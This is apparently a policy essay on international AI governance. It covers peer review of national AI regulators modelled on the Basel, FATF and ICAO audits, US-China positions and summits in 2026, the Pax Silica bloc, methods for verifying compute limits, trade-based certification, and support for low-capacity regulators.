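An authority can have legal powers and never use them, and other governments have little right to complain unless they have all agreed to outside checks. Governments have agreed to such checks in banking, financial crime and aviation. Aviation audits aren't strictly peer review, because an international organisation runs them, but they also check whether authorities use their powers.

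| | Basel Committee | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Rules on banks' capital and liquidity | Laws and action against money laundering and terrorist financing | Governments' oversight of air safety |
| Who inspects | Experts from other members' central banks and supervisors | Experts from other countries, with secretariat staff | ICAO's auditors, some of them on loan from governments |
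| What they examine | The text of the rules, and bank data on how much any departure matters | Laws, case records and interviews during a visit | Answers to several hundred set questions, and visits |
| Grades | Four, from compliant to non-compliant | Four for laws and four for results | A percentage, plus a public flag for a significant safety concern |
| After a bad grade | Publication and pressure from other members | Closer monitoring, then possibly a public "grey list" or "black list" | A plan to correct the faults; other countries may restrict the country's airlines |

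The Basel Committee's standards aren't legally binding, and a bad grade carries no penalty, but some governments still want a good one. Switzerland amended its rules while reviewers were assessing them in 2013, and the reviewers graded the amended rules compliant. In December 2014 the committee found the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law exempts banks from a capital charge on derivatives with certain customers. The EU has kept the exemption. The embarrassment of a bad grade seems to get governments to fix details, but not to reverse deliberate political choices.

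*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that being grey-listed by the FATF cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Banks and investors cause most of this loss without any government ordering them to. The lists also seem to lead countries to pass laws. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, though most countries still got poor results. Powerful countries have less to fear from the lists. In 2016 the US received the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF never put it on the grey list.

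In aviation, ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Thailand in 2015 after an audit. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the US downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017. The US did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. This is strong evidence that an audit can change how a government supervises an industry. The effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because they have become rarer for many other reasons.

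### What an AI version would need

Reviewers need an agreed text that says what governments must do, so that they can grade governments against it. The Hiroshima code can't fill this role because it addresses developers. The text wouldn't have to be a treaty, since neither the Basel standards nor the FATF's recommendations are treaties. A short first version could require governments to keep a list of covered models, check a sample of developers' safety claims each year, and pass on serious warnings to affected countries by a deadline.

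Reviewers should grade a country's laws separately from their results, as the FATF does. An inspector in Brussels would read a sample of files and record how long companies took to answer and whether anyone verified the answers. Reviewers could also assess how much a departure from the common standard matters, as the Basel Committee does. If one country set its compute threshold ten times higher than the others, they would count the models exempted as a result. Missing one obscure model would barely affect the country's grade, but it would fail if it missed half of the frontier models.

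Staffing looks manageable. If six regimes with frontier developers or strong testing institutes were each reviewed every three years, and each review took five experts three months, the work would come to 30 person-months a year, or two and a half full-time people shared among six governments. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The NSA is unlikely to show foreign reviewers how it picks covered models, so they would have to leave that part of the American regime ungraded and say so clearly. Rival governments that won't admit each other's reviewers at all would need technical checks instead.

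The review would also need consequences for poor results. Investors punish countries on the grey list, but they probably would not punish a country for supervising AI badly, since some might prefer weak supervision. Other regulators could refuse to rely on the assessments of a country with a poor grade, much as Japan and South Korea refused new Thai flights. That threat would matter only once regulators had started accepting each other's assessments. Until then, an AI review would work like the Basel one, helping willing governments find their mistakes but doing little to change the unwilling ones.

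### Measuring synergy

Two authorities can calculate the following figures from their own records. They would learn more from a change over two or three years than from any single value.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in covered models | Models both regimes cover, divided by models either covers | Both may cover the same models and exchange nothing |
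| Tests accepted elsewhere | Of the models both cover, the share for which one authority relied on a test done for the other | The accepted tests may be poor |
| Agreement on retest | Of accepted assessments that an authority rechecks at random, the share that hold up | Both teams may use the same flawed method |
| Hours to foreign notice | Median time from when the developer learns of an incident to when the other country's authority does | Leaving out incidents that nobody passed on |
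| Warnings that led to action | Share of foreign warnings after which the recipient tested, restricted or fixed something | Trivial actions count as much as important ones |

Suppose the EU covers 30 models and California covers 12 of the same ones, an overlap of 40%. If the AI Office relied on a test done for California for three of those 12 models, the reliance rate is 25%. Now suppose five incidents affected both places, and the foreign authority heard about three of them after 20, 30 and 200 hours and never heard about the other two. The median across all five is 200 hours. Leaving out the two it never heard about would lower the median to 30 hours and make notification look faster than it was.

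Governments more often count things that are easier to collect. Signatures show interest, but nearly all the signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention had yet to ratify it in October 2026. Summits and memoranda show that officials have met. A crosswalk shows that someone compared two texts, but it may not have saved companies any work. Counting a regulator's information requests is no better, because companies can answer every request without changing any model. Incident counts are the most misleading of these figures, because a rise could mean that AI systems are doing more harm or that companies have started to report honestly. Officials can't tell which without checking how many incidents came to light some other way.

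## Reaching rival powers and countries outside the arrangement

Peer review suits governments that are willing to share their files with each other. The US and China are not, and they are home to nearly all developers of frontier models. Some people conclude that a deal between these two would solve most of the problem and that agreements without them matter little, which would make most of the forums and joint tests among other countries unimportant. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) starts from a mild version of this view.

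### Whether two states are enough

The US and China own most of the world's AI hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 the US had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15%. These shares are rough, because the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

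Few other countries could train a model like Birch, a hypothetical model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training it in 90 days would take about 52,000 chips of the type used for Alder, each running at half its peak speed. The chips would draw roughly 73 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Two governments can also reach an agreement more easily than 193, because any of the 18,528 pairs among 193 governments could disagree.

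But a lead of seven months is short, and later models reach the same capability with less compute. Cedar, the model distilled from Birch, needed only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its own training, so an agreement that covered only the largest training runs would miss it. About 1,560 of the same chips could do that training in 90 days on 2.2 megawatts, and many companies outside both countries could rent that many.

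The hardware is spreading too. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate is 140,000 chips, enough for nearly three runs like Birch's. American companies and their partners are also building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

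Two powers would also write an agreement to address their own fears. Both worry about losing control of a powerful model, but neither has much reason to care whether a Russian network floods Moldova with false articles, or whether a model helps fraudsters who write in Kiswahili. The few-powers view is about right for restraining the largest training runs, as long as those runs need tens of thousands of chips, but it is a poor guide to incident reporting, testing in many languages and the misuse of models that anyone can download.

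### Where the US and China stand

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the first two meetings produced new trade and investment bodies and an agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

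Trump has consistently opposed going further. On the day of the September talks he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit ended with the incident channel but no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). His officials give two other reasons. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne). Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, wants governments to approach AI through opportunity rather than restriction (IANS, *US launches Pax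 Silica AI partnership*, 2026).

At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and he repeated the call in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry describes AI as a common asset of humanity and objects to drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive blocs.

Each position also suits the country that holds it. The leader in a race has reason to reject limits, and the country behind has reason to want limits on the leader and better access to chips. That doesn't mean either government is insincere. But Xi's support for safeguards would be more credible if China's own rules on catastrophic risk were binding, and American warnings about Chinese models would be more persuasive if Washington proposed a rule that both sides could follow.

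Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ.

| Account | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|
| Trump, speaking to NBC, as told in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) | The two leaders favour at least minimum guardrails but did not define "minimum" |
| The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) | Xi called for closer communication and coordination on safety risks, and for AI to stay under human control; no agreed guardrails |
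| Bessent, speaking to CNBC, as told by AsiaOne | Both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement |

The accounts are compatible if Trump was describing a shared sentiment. The Chinese readout records an agreed action plan for "strategic stability", but on AI it records only Xi's own appeal, and it doesn't mention the military understanding. On the same trip Trump rejected global AI regulation (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). Officials elsewhere should therefore assume that no guardrails exist until both governments publish the same ones. They did so in November 2024, when their readouts of a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden both recorded that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

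### Pax Silica and rival blocs

Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is an American-led group of about two dozen members that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US.

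The signatories intend to protect sensitive technologies, including the know-how to make them, and critical infrastructure such as ports and power supplies (Maxwell, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, 2026). They plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and resilience. Helberg argues for acting together because the designer of a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). The declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). It does not name China, but its language on economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfer leaves little doubt that it refers to China, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten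 Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

The US has hardened its attitude to members that also work with China. In January Helberg said he didn't want a "purity test" (Fortune, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, 2026). By August the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of a broader American statement on AI. The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Reuters, carried by GDN Online). Reuters couldn't determine when or in what form Washington would send it. At the time, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that every country has the right to choose its partners (ChinaTechNews.com, *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026).

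*A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, is China's fullest criticism of the November declaration. It argues that the pact will raise costs, slow development and cut other countries' companies off from the Chinese market, and that American export controls have already helped Chinese chipmakers grow. That growth also matters for safety, because once China makes enough good chips of its own, foreign governments lose their best means of counting Chinese computing power. The article's complaint about exclusive blocs is less convincing, coming from a government that has just founded an organisation of its own and is still in dispute with Washington over supplies of rare earths.

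Blocs could help a common response in some ways. Members that share customs data leave smugglers fewer routes, and a group that controls the chip supply could later attach safety conditions to it. But blocs also make the rivals more hostile. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when five teams each know only their own capability, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 44% to 67%, the figure in the earlier table. If each bloc merged its developers into one team, leaving two, the chance would drop to 33% even at full enmity. Pax Silica does not merge developers, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would go on racing each other inside it.

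*The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026) argues that governments can restrict the movement of hardware but not software. The blocs would then split the supply chain, while models and the harm they do would still cross between them. The political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica overdue but doubts that Washington should force countries to choose sides, partly because Trump's policies may not last (GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026)). A sensible compromise would be for Washington to set conditions on chips and minerals but not demand loyalty in return for cooperation on incident reporting and model testing. A country like Kazakhstan, which has contacts in both camps, could then pass on a warning that neither power would accept directly from the other.

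### How rivals could check each other

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Members of an agreement to limit AI training would also be tempted to cheat in secret. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compare ten ways to detect secret training runs and secret data centres in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Most of the practical ideas belong to the four kinds below.

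Each side declares its large data centres and their power capacity, and the other uses satellites and electricity data to look for undeclared ones. A site that draws Birch's 73 megawatts is hard to hide, but one that draws Cedar's 2.2 megawatts looks like any other commercial building.

**Chip records.** A register records the location of every advanced chip from factory to scrapyard. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has moved 50,000 of them to a hidden site. Inspectors who ask to see 60 chips picked at random from the register have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. The method fails if a factory never registered the chips, and it doesn't show who is using them. A chip can stay legally in one country while somebody in another uses it, so on 16 November the US tightened its controls on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power,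 according to AsiaOne.

Part of a register could be built from systems made for ordinary trade. In August the State Department invited bids for a system to verify cargo shipments cryptographically, starting in Panama. It offered up to $50 million, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner.

Inspectors can count chips and ask what they have been used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to check that one snapshot leads to the next, which would expose a false record. But inspectors would need access to the weights and training data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets.

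Nuclear inspectors faced a similar difficulty. Between 1996 and 2002, the US, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure weapons plutonium inside a closed container and show inspectors only a green or red light. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. An AI version might report only whether a training run stayed under an agreed limit. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, so they would probably need to build it together.

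**On-chip mechanisms** make the chip itself report where it is or how much it has computed. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) finds that much of the necessary technology already exists in commercial chips but needs hardening against owners who want to defeat it. Location is the simplest case. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Nvidia has developed optional location software. The politics may be harder than the engineering. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any.

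| Method | What it would detect | Maturity | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Large undeclared sites | High; arms control has long used declarations and satellites | Few, apart from military sites |
| Chip records | Missing or diverted chips | Medium; needs every advanced factory, including China's | Customers and order sizes |
| Inspections | False records of training | High for counting chips, low for checking training | Weights, data and methods, without a protective device |
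| On-chip mechanisms | Moved chips; eventually, oversized training runs | Low to medium; owners may tamper | Location and workload, and possibly a means of remote control |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is cautiously hopeful about verification because several independent methods could make up for each other's failures, but it stresses that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the tools. With today's tools, two rivals could probably enforce a cap on very large concentrations of chips, but they couldn't enforce a rule about what a model learns or how a company uses it internally. Work on better tools doesn't need to wait for a treaty, and neither side gives up much by doing it.

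### Making access conditional on good rules

Verification can expose cheating, but it doesn't give countries a reason to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a trade incentive. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, according to how well they regulate. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. Companies in an uncertified country would have a strong reason to press their government for better regulation.

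The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the agreement. Such restrictions would be harder to enforce for AI, because a customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned gas but can't tell whether an uncertified model helped design the refrigerator. Controls on chips are more practical than controls on imports.

The threat to withhold chips is also weakest against China, which expects to go without them. Washington already refuses to sell China anything better than Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and Bessent says few Chinese orders for it have come in. Offering to restore access in return for inspections might achieve more, at least until Chinese chips catch up. Pax Silica controls some of the right goods but attaches a different condition to them. The draft letter asked members to stay out of competing groups, and the passages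 Reuters quoted did not mention how well members regulate AI.

Critics of certification object that rich countries would write standards that poor countries would have to pay to meet. A country that has never built a frontier model could lose access to chips because it can't afford a regulator. Supporters can reply that the standards should match what each country does. A country with no large data centres would have little to prove, and members could fund the remaining compliance costs and give newcomers a vote on the standards.

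Trade law partly supports that reply. In the 1990s the US barred shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. It gave Caribbean and other nearby suppliers three years and technical help, but gave Asian exporters about four months. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 WTO judges ruled that the US was discriminating unjustifiably. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that let countries use other methods of comparable effectiveness. To survive a similar challenge, a certification scheme for AI would need to give countries equal time, equal help and freedom over methods. It would be fair only if the help arrived before the deadline.

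### Countries with few regulators

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. Newer bodies have filled some of the gaps.

| Forum | Members | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | 47 jurisdictions in 2024 | Most of Africa |
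| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | China, India, all of Latin America, and every African country except Kenya |
| Pax Silica | About two dozen | China, and also Canada and Mexico |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories in July 2026 | The US and most of its allies |
| UN Global Dialogue | More than 160 delegations | Few countries, but it makes no rules |

Low-capacity countries are therefore best represented in the bodies whose members decide the least. Wealth and closeness to Washington don't guarantee a seat either. Pax Silica omits Canada and Mexico, which Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists among the criticisms of the grouping.

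Governments have offered plenty of help with AI, but little of it pays for regulators. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, and in February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and computing power. The US announced $250 million for minerals, factories and chip supply chains through Pax Silica, although Bureaucracy Times couldn't establish how much of it Congress had approved. Employing three regulators in each of 100 countries, at an assumed $60,000 per regulator, would cost $18 million a year, or 7% of the US sum.

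Some of the investment is unwelcome. Maxwell cites a New York Times report that more than 70 Philippine organisations have formed a network against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub. They fear it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. A government that can barely assess a project like this is unlikely to check its developers' safety claims.

A country can easily copy the EU's AI Act, but having the law without staff to enforce it can be worse than having no law. Foreign regulators may assume that somebody in the country reads incident reports, and a developer could register there and truthfully claim to be under a strict law. Shipping has long had a similar problem, because owners register ships in countries that inspect them lightly. Since 1982, European port authorities have responded by jointly inspecting foreign ships that call at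 their ports, whatever flag they fly, and detaining the dangerous ones. Larger AI regulators could likewise test any model offered in their markets, wherever its developer is registered. This would protect their own people, but it would protect people elsewhere only if the regulators published the results.

Drug regulation offers a model for helping small AI regulators directly. The World Health Organization assesses certain drugs and shares its full reports with national authorities, which aim to decide whether to approve them within 90 days without repeating the work. A Ghanaian or Bolivian AI regulator could likewise use a test report from Singapore and spend its own time on what outsiders can't judge, such as local languages and scams. It would need the full report and a named contact who can answer questions, which is more than most joint exercises have given countries outside the lead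 group.

### What rivals might agree on first

Rivals are most likely to agree where both fear the same outcome, neither gains a lead by holding back, and neither has to open its laboratories. Human control of major military decisions comes close to meeting these conditions, if Bessent's account is right. Such control would be hard to verify, but each government has its own reasons not to let software start a war. The two sides would still have to define "major".

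Fraud is a less obvious candidate for cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi said that joint work against telecommunications and online fraud had produced results and could go further, according to Xinhua. Criminals increasingly use AI for such scams, and the two countries' police forces already know each other. Sharing evidence about how fraudsters misuse particular models would reveal little about either country's most advanced research. Both governments also want to keep terrorists from stealing or misusing capable models, though each would suspect the other of using any security exchange to look for weaknesses. Cooperation in these areas would not slow the AI race, but it would give officials practice at responding to each other.

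Rivals can agree to major concessions without a disaster to frighten them. Washington and Moscow signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, with no such crisis, and it lets each side inspect the other's stations at any time. Some people think a disaster has to come first, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 supports that view. The two governments set up a hotline the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. But disasters can also divide rivals, as Covid-19 did when the US and China blamed each other. Governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, without the US.

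Waiting for a crisis is also risky because it may be too small to change policy or too large to recover from. The AI incidents of July 2026 didn't change Trump's mind about regulation, and one large enough to do so might kill many people or be impossible to reverse. A crisis also leaves little time to design an agreement. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis within ten months partly because diplomats had been negotiating one since 1958 and knew exactly where they disagreed. No comparable draft exists for AI, but the people who could write one can start before a crisis frightens their leaders.
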